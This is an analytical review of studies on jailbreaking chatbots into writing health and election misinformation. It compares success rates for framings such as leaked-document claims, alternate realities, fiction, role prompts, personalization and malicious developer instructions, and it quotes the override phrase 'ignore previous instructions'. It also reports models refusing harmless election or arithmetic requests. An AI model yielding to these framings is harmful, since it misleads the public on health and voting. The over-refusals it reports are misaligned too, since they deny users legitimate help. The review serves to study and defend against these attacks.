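Hussain and colleagues report this as a false positive rate of 1.8%, which is 18 out of 981. But a judge can only make this mistake on an answer that contains no misinformation, and there were far fewer of those. The researchers count 825 successful answers, which leaves 156. If the 18 mistakes are among the 825, and the judge missed no real successes, there were 174 answers without misinformation. The judge then wrongly flagged

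$$\frac{18}{174}\approx10\%$$

of them. Removing the mistakes lowers the overall success rate only slightly, from 84.1% to 82.3%, because most answers did contain misinformation. The same judge would be much less suitable for a test in which models usually refuse.

### Success by model and by type of prompt

The prompts succeeded 89.0% of the time on Llama, 85.9% on GPT-3.5 and 80.7% on Gemini. These rates work out to 836 successes in all, 11 more than the researchers count elsewhere, a difference of about one percentage point. The success rate was almost the same for each claim, at 85.1% for the hoax, 84.4% for vaccines and mpox, and 83.1% for colloidal silver.

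The type of prompt mattered more. The researchers sorted the 109 prompts into nine types and reported success rates for five. The combined rate for the other four can be calculated from the totals.

| Type of prompt | Number of prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| New leaked documents and scientific proof | 15 | 94.3% |
| Alternate reality and perspectives | 32 | 90.6% |
| Conspiracies, political control and manipulation | 5 | 89.0% |
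| Government reports and misinformation | 5 | 84.7% |
| Peer-reviewed sources, hidden truths, health effects and scientific debate (four types) | 46 | about 80% |
| Crisis narratives | 6 | 59.3% |

The leaked-document prompts refer to secret evidence, whistleblowers or concealed research. Hussain and colleagues attribute the prompts' success to their air of authority, in line with earlier findings that models tend to follow authoritative instructions. As with the invented survey of Ben Nevis, the user presents evidence that the model can't check. Here, the supposed secrecy also explains why the model has no record of it.

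Crisis narratives invent or exaggerate an emergency, and some rely on personal testimony. The researchers suspect that models identify such anecdotes as unverifiable. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a leaked document is unverifiable too.

The order of the top two prompt types in the table is uncertain. Leaked documents lead alternate realities by less than four points, but with only 15 leaked-document prompts, a single prompt that failed in every run would lower their rate by almost seven. The order also reversed when Gemini scored how fully each answer obeyed the prompt, from 0 (full rejection) to 1 (full obedience). On this scale, alternate realities came first (0.923) and leaked documents second (0.898). The gap between these two types and the crisis narratives is much wider, although it is based on six prompts.

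Gemini also scored whether a model added new misinformation to what the prompt already contained, as described in the appendix. The highest average for any type was 0.467, for government reports, followed by 0.393 for leaked documents. The models seem mostly to have restated or elaborated falsehoods from the prompt. That could still help someone who already has a false claim and wants a polished post or a list of fake references.

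### Prompts that had already worked

For the main test, the researchers kept only prompts that had succeeded on GPT-3.5 at least once, so the rates don't measure how often a newly written prompt would work.

Selection of this kind raises the measured rate even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose each candidate prompt has its own probability $p$ of working on GPT-3.5, and the researchers try it once and keep it if it works. A prompt with a high $p$ is more likely to survive, so the average success rate of the surviving prompts is

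$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}=E[p]+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{E[p]}.$$

$E[p]$ is the average over all candidates, and the extra term is never negative. If half the candidates work 90% of the time and half work 10% of the time, the average candidate works 50% of the time, but the survivors work 82% of the time. A measured rate of 82% would be a poor measure of the attacker's real ability.

Hussain and colleagues don't report how many candidates failed, so the size of this effect in their study is unknown. Returning the failures to GPT-3.5 for another attempt probably raised the success rate further, because it gave the attacker information about what its target refused. Even so, the selected prompts failed in about 14% of their new runs on GPT-3.5. Differences in scoring may explain some of these failures, but the failures also fit the earlier finding that one success is a poor predictor of the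 next attempt's result.

The rates for Llama and Gemini are less directly affected, because nobody chose the prompts for working on these models. But a prompt that works on one model often works on others, so discarding the prompts that failed on GPT-3.5 probably also removed many that Llama and Gemini would have refused. The high rates on both models still show that prompts developed on one model can work on others without adjustment.

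Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and they must measure those quantities validly. Comparing the results of Hussain and colleagues with those of Shen and colleagues fails the first condition. Shen and colleagues' jailbreak prompts from the eleven large families succeeded 68.5% of the time on GPT-3.5, compared with 85.9% for Hussain and colleagues' prompts. But Shen and colleagues used prompts that people had posted, while Hussain and colleagues kept only prompts that had worked, so the difference is not evidence that a language model writes better jailbreaks than people do.

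The comparison between Llama and Gemini comes closer to meeting both conditions, because they received the same prompts and neither was the model used for selection. Its main weakness is that Gemini, which had the lowest success rate, graded its own answers. Lenient grading could explain part of the eight-point gap, and the 20 human labels are too few to rule this out.

### No plain requests for comparison

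Neither the main text nor the appendices report a baseline rate of how often the models produced misinformation without a jailbreak. An illustration at the start of the paper shows one user's query and one jailbreak prompt side by side, with the models' answers to both.

It is therefore unclear how much of the misinformation the jailbreak prompts caused. Earlier results don't settle this, because plain requests always failed in Yu and colleagues' experiment but worked about half the time in Kang and colleagues' test.

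It is also unclear what counts as a plain request, since a user could ask whether colloidal silver is safe for babies, ask the model to confirm that it is, or ask for a post saying so. A model that correctly answers no might still write the post, much as it would write a speech for one side of a school debate. Many of the study's prompts asked for a post, an endorsement or a set of references, so a useful baseline would ask for the same thing without the jailbreak framing.

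### The missing rates for the three tactics

The nine types of prompt, which do not correspond to the three tactics, came from topic modelling, a method that finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same texts. The researchers tried between two and ten topics, chose the number that scored best on a standard statistical measure, and named the topics after reading their keywords. They then assigned each prompt to a type by hand, using the first match when several types fitted.

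Virtualization comes closest to having its own rate, because the alternate-reality type includes prompts set in invented worlds. But that type also includes assumed identities and unusual perspectives, so its 90.6% rate combines virtualization with ordinary role play, and the paper doesn't report the two separately.

Prompts of other types also use invented settings. "Imagine" is a keyword for five of the ten topics listed in the appendix, though not for the alternate-reality topic. Among the printed examples, one government-reports prompt and one hidden-truths prompt open by asking the model to imagine something, and the health-effects prompt asks it to imagine being an influencer who promotes alternative medicine. Comparing alternate realities with the other types therefore partly means comparing some imaginary settings with others, which may be why the difference is only eight or nine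 points.

The general instructions that the researchers sent with the prompts complicate the results further, because they also assume an imagined world. They certainly accompanied the prompts during selection and probably also in the main test. If so, every answer in the study was given within a fiction, even the answers to prompts about leaked documents. The 94.3% for that type would then measure two tactics combined, and the study would have no prompts without virtualization for comparison. The instructions also covered the length and style of the answer, and the researchers had noticed that longer answers left more room for disclaimers.

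The test has no rate for opposite-role prompting. The keywords for alternate realities include "debate" and "side", which may come from prompts with two opposed speakers, but none of the printed examples includes a request for two answers. A test that counts any explicit misinformation would also need a rule for scoring such prompts, because a judge could reasonably score a reply either way if the normal role corrects the falsehood and the opposing role asserts it.

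The study reports no rate for knowledge-cutoff references either. The closest example is a prompt that describes a supposed 2025 medical breakthrough involving colloidal silver. The study examined products available in late 2024, so the date falls after the models' training data. However, the prompt invents a recent event without mentioning the cutoff, so it isn't strictly a cutoff reference.

That example belongs to the crisis narratives, the least successful type. The type's low success rate doesn't show that claims about recent events work badly, because it has only six prompts and also includes fabricated emergencies and personal testimony. In their discussion, Hussain and colleagues count "time-based deception" among the most successful strategies, but the only support they give is the initial trial, where it was "mostly effective".

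### Comparison with ordinary health questions

If jailbreak prompts differ clearly from ordinary health questions, a filter could stop them before they reach the model. To look for differences, the researchers compared 96 of their own prompts with 96 messages from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers keep their chats. They searched WildChat for messages about COVID-19, mpox, and colloidal silver or alternative medicine, and took 32 on each of these three topics.

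| Feature (average) | Jailbreak prompts | WildChat messages |
|---|---|---|
| Length (apparently in characters) | 938 | 2,556 |
| Punctuation marks | 10 | 87 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Dale–Chall score (higher means harder to read) | 10.4 | 10.8 |

The jailbreak prompts were shorter and had a more varied vocabulary. Earlier work found the opposite on both measures, probably because it examined the kind of long prompts people shared online. A filter that looks for long, repetitive prompts would miss the ones in this study.

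Hussain and colleagues suggest that the varied vocabulary reflects academic language meant to sound credible. Length may explain part of it, because a longer text repeats common words. "The dog saw the cat" has four distinct words out of five, a share of 0.8. If the sentence continues "and the cat saw the dog", the share falls to five out of eleven, or 0.45. The WildChat messages were nearly three times as long as the prompts. But the researchers found similar shares for all three topics, even though the COVID-19 messages averaged 3,766 characters and the mpox messages 1,311. If length were the only cause, the mpox messages should have had a clearly higher share.

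Word choice may be more useful to a filter. Typical verbs in the jailbreak prompts were "agree", "confirm", "prove" and "verify", while WildChat users more often wrote "have", "use", "make" and "help". The jailbreak prompts also mentioned citations, primary sources and medical experts more often. The researchers recommend filters that look for prompts combining demands for confirmation with alternate identities or realities.

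They did not test such a filter, and it would face harder cases than these 96 messages. The keyword search returned many conversations on other subjects, with phrases such as "music preferences", "supply chains" and "jumper's knee". A message about music is easy to tell from a prompt about a vaccine hoax. A filter would be most likely to wrongly block people who have come across one of these rumours and want to check it. They too might ask the model to confirm a claim and cite primary sources, but the comparison set wasn't designed to include them. GPT-3.5 also wrote all the jailbreak prompts, so some of their shared vocabulary may just reflect its style.

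### Detecting the false answers

Another option is to catch misinformation after a model has written it. The researchers trained four simple classifiers on words and phrases of up to four words, giving more weight to those frequent in one text but rare in the others. Each task used equal numbers of two kinds of text. The researchers repeatedly trained the classifiers on part of the data and tested them on the rest, and the table gives the best average accuracy.

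| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tell jailbreak misinformation from accurate Reddit posts | 99.3% |
| Tell jailbreak misinformation from Reddit misinformation | 99.0% |
| Tell Reddit misinformation from accurate Reddit posts | 86.5% |

The last task is the hardest because both kinds of post come from Reddit and have a similar style. People write about their own symptoms and treatments whether or not their claims are true, so vocabulary offers fewer clues. By contrast, the chat models wrote structured arguments in a confident tone and relied less on anecdotes than Reddit users did.

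The two scores near 99% probably reflect the classifier's ability to recognize machine-written text more than its ability to recognize falsehood. In the middle row, both kinds of text are misinformation, so the classifier can only have learned to tell them apart by who wrote them or what they were about. All the jailbreak answers concerned the same three claims, so a phrase like "colloidal silver" would be enough to identify many of them.

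The classifiers' training data may also have included near-copies of the test answers. Each prompt produced up to nine answers, and the researchers don't mention keeping answers to the same prompt together when they divided the data. If a prompt produced eight successful answers and a random fifth of the data was set aside for testing, the chance that a given test answer had none of the other seven in the training data is about $0.2^7$, or one in 78,000. Testing the classifiers on answers about a fourth false claim would have been more demanding.

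Of the 791 Reddit misinformation posts, 631 came from a collection by Ramesh, Gursale and colleagues, in *Leveraging LLMs for Identifying types of Misinformation on Reddit*, whose categories include satire and "content generated by bots" as well as misleading news. Hussain and colleagues list 305 posts from forums named after language models (gpt35, gpt4 and vicuna). If bots wrote those posts, almost two fifths of the Reddit misinformation is also machine-written, which weakens the comparison between people and models.

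Gemini labelled the other 160 posts as misinformation, but a manual review found that it was wrong about 20 of them, or one in eight. It mistook personal experiences for medical advice and took sarcasm literally, as when a user joked about asking the internet for a diagnosis. The researchers reported that Gemini's labels matched human labels on 95.5% of a sample of 200 posts. However, Gemini flagged only about 6% of the posts it examined, so labelling every post accurate would probably also have matched the human labels about nine times out of ten.

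The origin of the posts casts doubt on the 86.5% as well. All the accurate posts came from two collections, one of posts from health forums and one that the researchers gathered by keyword. The 631 posts from Ramesh and colleagues were all on the misinformation side. A classifier that could tell only which collection a post came from, and called everything from the other two accurate, would get 631 false posts and all 791 accurate ones right:

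$$\frac{631+791}{1582}\approx89.9\%.$$

This is higher than the best score in the study, so even the results on the hardest task can't show that the classifiers learned anything about truth. A better test would use true and false posts from the same forums, along with accurate health advice written by the same chat models. The study included no such advice, so a classifier that flagged everything a chatbot wrote would have done just as well on the jailbreak answers.

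## Other evidence on framed requests for false content

A jailbreak frame can only help if the model would have refused the plain request. Hussain and colleagues didn't report how often their models produced misinformation without a jailbreak, but several other studies tested plain requests for false health and political claims, and chatbots complied with many of them. When a chatbot refused, a role-play or fiction frame sometimes, but not always, got it to comply.

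### Topics where jailbreak prompts did worse

Shen and colleagues took 13 topics from OpenAI's usage policy. Misinformation is not one of them, but the policy listed disinformation among eight activities under fraud, including scams, plagiarism and spam. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions for each topic, and the researchers asked these questions on their own and inside 55 jailbreak prompts. The table gives success rates for the three topics closest to false content.

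| Topic | Model | Plain request | Average jailbreak prompt | Best jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | GPT-3.5 | 0.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| Fraud | GPT-4 | 9.3% | 62.3% | 99.2% |
| Health consultation | GPT-3.5 | 60.0% | 61.6% | 99.3% |
| Health consultation | GPT-4 | 47.3% | 68.7% | 100% |
| Political lobbying | GPT-3.5 | 96.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
| Political lobbying | GPT-4 | 97.3% | 91.0% | 100% |

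GPT-3.5 answered nearly all the lobbying questions without a jailbreak prompt, so adding one could have raised the answer rate by at most 3.3 percentage points. The average prompt lowered it by 7.1 points. The best prompt did not lower it, which supports Shen and colleagues' view that poor prompt design was the main cause of the drop.

A jailbreak prompt can therefore have two opposite effects. Let $b$ be the share of requests that a model answers when asked plainly. Let $u$ be the share of its refusals that the prompt turns into answers, and $r$ the share of its answers that the prompt turns into refusals. The success rate with the prompt is then

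$$b(1-r)+(1-b)u.$$

For political lobbying on GPT-3.5, $b$ is 0.967. To bring the rate down to 89.6%, the average prompt must have turned between 7% and 11% of the answers into refusals, depending on $u$.

The 1.6-point rise for health consultation on GPT-3.5 could be the net result of two much larger, opposite effects. If the prompts overcame 63% of refusals, as they did for fraud, they must also have made the model refuse 39% of the health questions it would otherwise have answered. The rise is too small to mean much in any case, because ChatGLM, the small open model that judged the answers, agreed with human labels on only 89.8% of a sample of 400.

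On Google's PaLM 2, the jailbreak prompts raised the average success rate across all 13 topics only from 52.8% to 55.5%, because losses on some topics nearly offset gains on others. The rate rose from 12.7% to 49.3% for illegal activity but fell from 91.3% to 65.2% for financial advice and from 98.7% to 72.3% for political lobbying.

This test counts a success whenever the model answers the question, whether or not the answer is true. A correct answer to the health question about the best treatments for a liver problem would count, and so would an honest campaign email. The fraud questions are closer to deception, but if GPT-4 divided them evenly among the eight activities, fewer than four concerned disinformation. The baselines are therefore better evidence about how jailbreak prompts interact with refusals than about false content.

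### How the wording of a plain request changes the baseline

In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, Chen and Shu sent ChatGPT seven kinds of request, a hundred times each, and counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. None of the requests used a role or an invented world.

| What the request asked for | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Any piece of misinformation | 5% |
| Misinformation of a given type in a given field, such as a health rumour | 9% |
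| Misinformation made by altering a supplied passage | 87% |
| A paraphrase of a supplied misleading passage | 100% |
| A more convincing rewrite of a supplied misleading passage | 100% |
| A news story based on a supplied misleading sentence | 100% |
| A piece of news, with no facts supplied | 100% |

Chen and Shu suggest that the last four succeeded because the requests contained no openly unsafe word such as "misinformation". The request to alter a passage did contain that word, but it still succeeded 87% of the time, which surprised them. One possible reason is that supplying a passage makes the task look like ordinary editing.

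The 5% and 100% figures measure different tasks. A user who asks for any piece of misinformation wants the model to invent a falsehood, but a user who asks for a paraphrase already has one, and the model may have no reason to refuse unless it recognizes the passage as false. In the request for news with no facts supplied, the user hasn't asked for anything false, but a model without access to current events has to make up names, dates and quotations.

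These invented details came from the request least likely to look like an attack, and they were also the hardest for people to spot. Ten people recruited online recognized only 9.6% of such stories as false, compared with 24.2% of the convincing rewrites and 40.7% of false items written by humans. Most of the invented falsehoods were probably of little use to a propagandist, however, because the user hadn't chosen what they would be.

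These results may help explain why plain requests always failed in Yu and colleagues' experiment, where participants typically asked outright for a fake news story. A plain request for the same story without the word "fake" might have succeeded. Models also sometimes comply with openly unreasonable requests. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that language models tended to put helpfulness ahead of critical reasoning when asked for illogical medical content, even when they had the knowledge to recognize the problem.

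### Health disinformation in 2023

Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024), in *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*, began with plain requests and used framed ones only where those failed. In September 2023 they sent each of five chatbots 40 requests for blog posts claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. Each post was to include a patient testimonial, a doctor testimonial, and two realistic journal references, which the chatbot could make up if necessary.

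Three of the chatbots wrote 113 of the 120 posts requested from them. ChatGPT, running GPT-4, wrote all 40. Google's Bard wrote 37 and HuggingChat, running Meta's Llama 2, wrote 36. Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude 2 refused every request.

The researchers then tried two frames on Copilot and Claude. In one, they told the chatbot that the text was for fictional purposes. In the other, they asked it to play a doctor who writes blogs and knows that the claims are true. They made 40 attempts with each frame on each chatbot, and all 160 failed. Claude said it couldn't take on fictional roles, which resembles the refusals of harmless role play that Wei and colleagues saw in an earlier version of Claude.

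This was a sensible way to find out whether someone could obtain the posts, but the researchers tried frames only on the two most resistant chatbots, so we can learn little from the results about how much frames help in general. Hussain and colleagues selected in the opposite direction, keeping only prompts that had already worked.

The test did help locate the safeguards. ChatGPT and Copilot both used GPT-4, so Copilot's refusals probably came from something Microsoft added. The researchers used Claude through Poe, which offers many companies' models. Claude also refused on Anthropic's website, and Llama 2 complied on Poe, so Claude's refusals came from the model rather than Poe.

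Some of the successful answers contained warnings. ChatGPT added a disclaimer to 37 of its 40 posts, saying, for example, that the content was fictional or that readers should check with a doctor. The disclaimers came after the references, where a user could easily find and delete them.

Menz and colleagues reported their findings to the developers and asked them to confirm receipt. Only Anthropic and Poe did so, although Claude had written none of the posts. Twelve weeks after the first test, the researchers sent each chatbot five more requests on each claim:

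| Chatbot | September 2023 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Complied with plain requests | Complied only with a frame |
| Copilot | Refused plain and framed requests | Complied with plain requests |
| Bard | Complied with most plain requests | Complied with plain requests |
| HuggingChat | Complied with most plain requests | Complied with plain requests |
| Claude 2 | Refused plain and framed requests | Refused plain and framed requests |

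ChatGPT had at first produced false content without a frame but later required one, while Copilot had at first refused even with a frame but later complied without one. A frame's usefulness can evidently change within three months. The developers have not commented, so it is unclear whether either change was deliberate. Bard had also moved to a new model, Gemini Pro, but had not become more resistant.

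The paper gives an overall refusal rate of 5% (7 out of 150) across both rounds for the three chatbots that complied in September. All seven refusals occurred in September, so the figure apparently excludes the plain requests that ChatGPT refused in December.

Whether a chatbot complied also depended on the claim. In December, Bard and HuggingChat wrote posts about sunscreen without any frame but refused to claim that vaccines cause autism, even with a frame. Copilot made the vaccine claim when asked plainly, and ChatGPT made it when given a frame. A success rate based on one or two claims may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate for other claims.

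### The same frames on newer chatbots

Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison of plain and framed requests on recent products, in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*. In late November 2025 they put 90 requests to each of six chatbots, using a set of requests from the 2023 study. The requests covered six false health claims. Thirty were plain, 30 asked the chatbot to play a role and 30 used the fiction frame. Unlike Menz and colleagues, they tried all three kinds on every chatbot. Two reviewers coded the answers and never disagreed.

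| Chatbot | Model | Plain | Role | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-5.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0% | 100% | 93% |
| Copilot | GPT-5 | 47% | 70% | 83% |
| Meta AI | Llama 4 | 47% | 93% | 80% |
| Grok | Grok 4 | 63% | 33% | 83% |

Across all six chatbots, the success rate was 26% for plain requests, 49% with a role and 57% with fiction. However, the frames had no effect on ChatGPT and Claude, while on Gemini they accounted for every success. A tester who tried only plain requests would have rated Gemini as safe as the other two. Modi and colleagues conclude that Gemini's protection depended mainly on how the user phrased the request.

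Grok was the exception, producing disinformation less often in a role than when asked plainly (10 times out of 30, compared with 19). The gap may partly be chance, because the groups were so small, but it could also have the same cause as the fall in Shen and colleagues' lobbying results. A role adds instructions, and some of them may lead the model to refuse.

The study counted an answer as disinformation only if it presented the false claim as fact without a correction or disclaimer, whereas Menz and colleagues had also counted posts with disclaimers. ChatGPT's count on plain requests fell from 40 out of 40 in September 2023 to zero, but 37 of the earlier posts had carried disclaimers, and some might not have counted under the newer rule. Much of the drop is probably real, since Modi and colleagues describe ChatGPT's later answers as consistent refusals.

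They also say Copilot has got worse since 2023, when it rejected every plain request. It did so in September 2023, but it was already complying with plain requests by December, so most of the decline may have happened in those first three months.

The perfect scores also call for some caution. The requests came from a 2024 study that published its prompts in a supplementary file, so developers could have trained their models to refuse them. And zero successes in 90 attempts doesn't rule out a low success rate. A chatbot that complied 3% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of complying with none of 90 independent attempts, and someone who kept trying would probably succeed eventually.

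Repeating an attack may make it more likely to succeed. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* describes a test that used four consecutive rounds of prompt attacks to get false medical descriptions with supporting references. Copilot, this time running a GPT-4o reasoning model, produced them in 35 of 50 cases, and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did so in nearly all cases. If each case allowed four independent tries, a 26% success rate per try would produce Copilot's 70%. The result is therefore hard to compare with rates from single requests.

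The role and fiction frames in the two health studies only resemble the community tactics. Saying that a text is for fiction doesn't set up a simulated world, and the doctor is a single persona. Neither study tested knowledge-cutoff references. The jump on Gemini shows that a short frame can be enough, but it doesn't show that a longer one would work on ChatGPT or Claude.

### Instructions from a developer

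A business can build a chatbot on another company's model and give it standing instructions. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) used such instructions to tell five models to answer health questions incorrectly in a formal, scientific tone. They asked each model ten questions twice, and 88 of the 100 answers were false. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta each gave false answers all 20 times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8 times.

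The questions were ordinary. Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025) gives the example of whether sunscreen causes skin cancer, and notes that users can't see the standing instructions. The person asking is therefore the victim, whereas in most jailbreaks the person typing wants the false text and knows it is false.

The instructions told the models directly what to do, with a developer's authority but no story or opposing role. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a developer's instructions above a user's, which may explain why such direct orders worked so often. Claude's results are consistent with this. It gave false answers 40% of the time here but never in the two studies where the instructions came from a user. But those studies used other versions of Claude and different requests, so the comparison is loose.

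The study's abstract does not mention asking the same questions without the instructions. Models would presumably have answered most of them correctly, since the claims are well-known myths, but they may still have gotten some wrong. In NewsGuard's audits, chatbots repeated some false claims without being told to lie.

The researchers also found that they could set up a similar chatbot in OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish customized versions of ChatGPT. Someone could therefore use a chatbot to mislead visitors about health directly, instead of collecting false text and posting it elsewhere.

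### Election disinformation

Models were similarly compliant in political tests. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested 13 models on 2,200 malicious requests set in the UK. Some were for false information about where, when or how to vote in a particular area, and others concerned invented misconduct by members of Parliament.

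The requests followed the stages of a campaign, from writing a false news article, to creating social media accounts to spread it, to adding posts and replies that suggest public interest. Most of the models broadly complied. The study measured compliance with instructions rather than the effect of a jailbreak frame, so it provides a baseline but no framed results to compare with it.

It did include another useful control, a set of 50 harmless requests about elections. The few models that refused malicious requests also refused harmless ones, and they were more likely to refuse to write from a right-wing perspective. The subject of elections seems to have triggered those refusals more than deception did. A frame that overcame them might only make the request look less political.

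Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment by Spitale and colleagues on the older GPT-3, which complied less often when the requested tweets were false. Without a jailbreak, it fulfilled 80 of 102 requests for false tweets and 99 of 101 requests for accurate ones.

Compliance matters more because readers often can't recognize the results as machine-written. Williams and colleagues found that, for almost all the models released since 2022, people failed more than half the time to tell the models' campaign material from human writing. People judged two models' writing to be more human, on average, than the human writers' work. The experiments didn't measure whether the material changed anyone's opinion.

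### Personalization as an accidental frame

Some additions to a request can lower refusals even though nobody designed them as a jailbreak. In *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*, Zugecova, Macko and colleagues (2024) asked six models for news articles supporting six false narratives, including the claims that the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha was staged and that cannabis kills cancer. They used three versions of each request. The baseline named no target audience, the second version named one, such as parents, students or European conservatives, and the third also described it.

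Zugecova and colleagues collected 2,268 articles, using seven audiences and three attempts at each combination. Models refused less often when the request named an audience, and the researchers say that personalization was "effectively functioning as a jailbreak".

Most models rarely refused. A judge model found refusals in 66% of the answers from Google's Gemma 2, 7% from Falcon, 5% from Llama 3.1 and no more than 1% from GPT-4o, Mistral Nemo and Vicuna. Each model wrote 378 articles, so Gemma produced roughly five in six of all the refusals and probably accounted for most of the reduction in refusals. Personalization could hardly have lowered GPT-4o's refusal rate, which was already close to zero.

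The added description affected Gemma even though it doesn't hide the false narrative or present it as fiction. It may make the request look more like ordinary marketing or journalism, where writing for a particular audience is normal. Competing objectives could also explain the effect, since the description gives the model more harmless instructions to follow. The study wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

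Most of the articles supported their assigned narrative. The judge model classed 266 as disagreeing with it, but 246 of these were refusals. When a model wrote an article instead of refusing, it rarely argued against the narrative. Zugecova and colleagues also note that being able to write targeted falsehoods doesn't prove a campaign would work. They cite research that found targeting small groups had limited persuasive effects, and an operator would still have to get the articles to readers.

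### What is known about influence operators

*Ignore All Previous Instructions* (Day, Jezierska and Woodgate, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2024 disclosure that five influence operations had used its models. Two were Russian, one was Chinese, one was Iranian and one belonged to a company in Israel. Their subjects included the war in Ukraine, the conflict in Gaza and elections in India. Williams and colleagues list further cases, including a bot farm organized by the Russian government and a network supporting Rwanda's ruling party.

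These accounts, as the two papers summarize them, don't mention jailbreak prompts, so they can't show whether operators copied any from Reddit or Discord. Shen and colleagues cite work that found jailbreak prompts in underground criminal services built on public language models, but selling access to such a service is different from running a political campaign.

The test results suggest that many operators would have had little need for a jailbreak. In 2023 and 2024, several leading models wrote false articles when asked plainly, and ChatGPT readily reworded false text that a user supplied. Much propaganda also consists of opinions, slogans and selective facts, which a model may have no reason to refuse. Before language models, operators had to pay people to write this material. Around the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed a team of 400 to publish almost 1,000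 pieces of content a week, or about two and a half per person. Such an organization would benefit from cheaper writing even if it used chatbots only for material they don't refuse to produce.

An operator can also avoid a company's safeguards by running an open model on its own computers. Williams and colleagues ran several of their models locally partly because they expected operators to do the same. Such use wouldn't appear in a report from OpenAI, which can observe only its own services. The known cases therefore leave out the operators with the least reason to use a jailbreak.

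### Turning the tactic against suspected bots

Social media users have used similar prompts to expose accounts they suspect are run by a language model. Day and colleagues discuss a widely shared screenshot of an account with a Russian flag that had been posting about the war in Ukraine. Another user told it to ignore its earlier instructions and give a recipe for cupcakes, and it did. Day and colleagues call this jailbreaking and present it as a peaceful way to resist misinformation, because it reveals how an account works without removing anyone's speech.

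The screenshot is unverified, and the paper argues for the practice but doesn't test it. The example also doesn't involve virtualization, opposite roles or a knowledge-cutoff reference. It is closer to prompt injection than jailbreaking, because an outsider's message overrides the account operator's instructions and few models would refuse to give a cupcake recipe. Hussain and colleagues found that models mostly refused when "ignore previous instructions" was used to seek misinformation, but a bot with weak instructions might still follow it for something harmless.

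Day and colleagues argue that a false accusation does little damage, because the request will just confuse a real person. They acknowledge that a bot can also resist the prompt and so seem authentic. The test is informative mainly when it succeeds. Suppose that half of the suspected accounts are bots, that 20% of bots supply the recipe and that 2% of people do so as a joke. An account that supplies it then has about a 91% chance of being a bot. For an account that doesn't, the chance falls only from 50% to 45%. As models get better at ignoring such messages, fewer bots will supply the recipe, and users will learn even less from a failed test.

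## Whether the shared prompts still work, and what stops them

Most of the jailbreak prompts shared in 2023 had stopped working on GPT-3.5 by the end of that year. Shen and colleagues ran the same prompts on three dated versions of the model and found that the average success rate of the eleven main families fell from 68.5% to 10.3%. Some newer models, such as Llama 3.1, almost always rejected well-known prompts, but DeepSeek-V3 answered every question asked inside one of them. Fictional framing remained a weak point for at least one leading model in July 2026. The strongest safeguards of 2026 protect against cyberattacks and biological weapons rather than false content.

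### Three versions of GPT-3.5

| Version | Plain requests | Main families, average prompt | Main families, best prompt on each topic | Other families, average prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% |

The June version was hardly more resistant to the shared prompts than the March version, although OpenAI could read them on public websites. The earliest of the five most effective prompts stayed online for more than 240 days. On the November version, 39 of the 55 prompts from the main families succeeded less than 10% of the time.

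The November model answered 41.6% of the questions when asked plainly but only 10.3% when a jailbreak prompt was added. The prompts therefore made it refuse at least 75% of the questions it would otherwise have answered, and more if some of the 10.3% were questions it refused when asked plainly. The model also refused harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, when Shen and colleagues put them inside prompts that no longer worked.

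The model seems to have recognized the prompts rather than the harm in the questions, since the rate for plain requests barely changed. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI added a safeguard without announcing it. Either a separate filter in front of the model or training the model to refuse anything that resembles a known jailbreak would explain the results. Rewording the prompts restored part of their effect, which is consistent with a safeguard that depends on familiar text.

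Some less common prompts also still worked. Of the 129 that the researchers sampled from outside the main families, three succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November version, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT. OpenAI may not have seen them, or not often enough for its safeguard to cover them.

### Three filters from 2023

Shen and colleagues also tested three filters that run outside the model, pairing them with the March version of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's moderation endpoint sorts answers into categories such as violence and hate. OpenChatKit's moderation model rates both the question and the answer on a five-step scale, and the researchers counted only the most serious rating as a detection. NeMo-Guardrails, a toolkit from Nvidia, has a second language model decide whether the question breaks the rules. The table shows how much each filter lowered the success rate, in percentage points.

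| Filter | Plain requests (41.0% unfiltered) | Average jailbreak prompt (68.5%) | Most effective prompt (99.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 0.2 | 9.1 | 43.1 |
| OpenChatKit | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| NeMo-Guardrails | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

None of the safeguards did much to stop the average prompt. The researchers blame the limited data that developers used to train such classifiers. NeMo-Guardrails had a further disadvantage in this test because it judged questions using the same version of GPT-3.5 that it was supposed to protect, so the judge probably had many of the same weaknesses.

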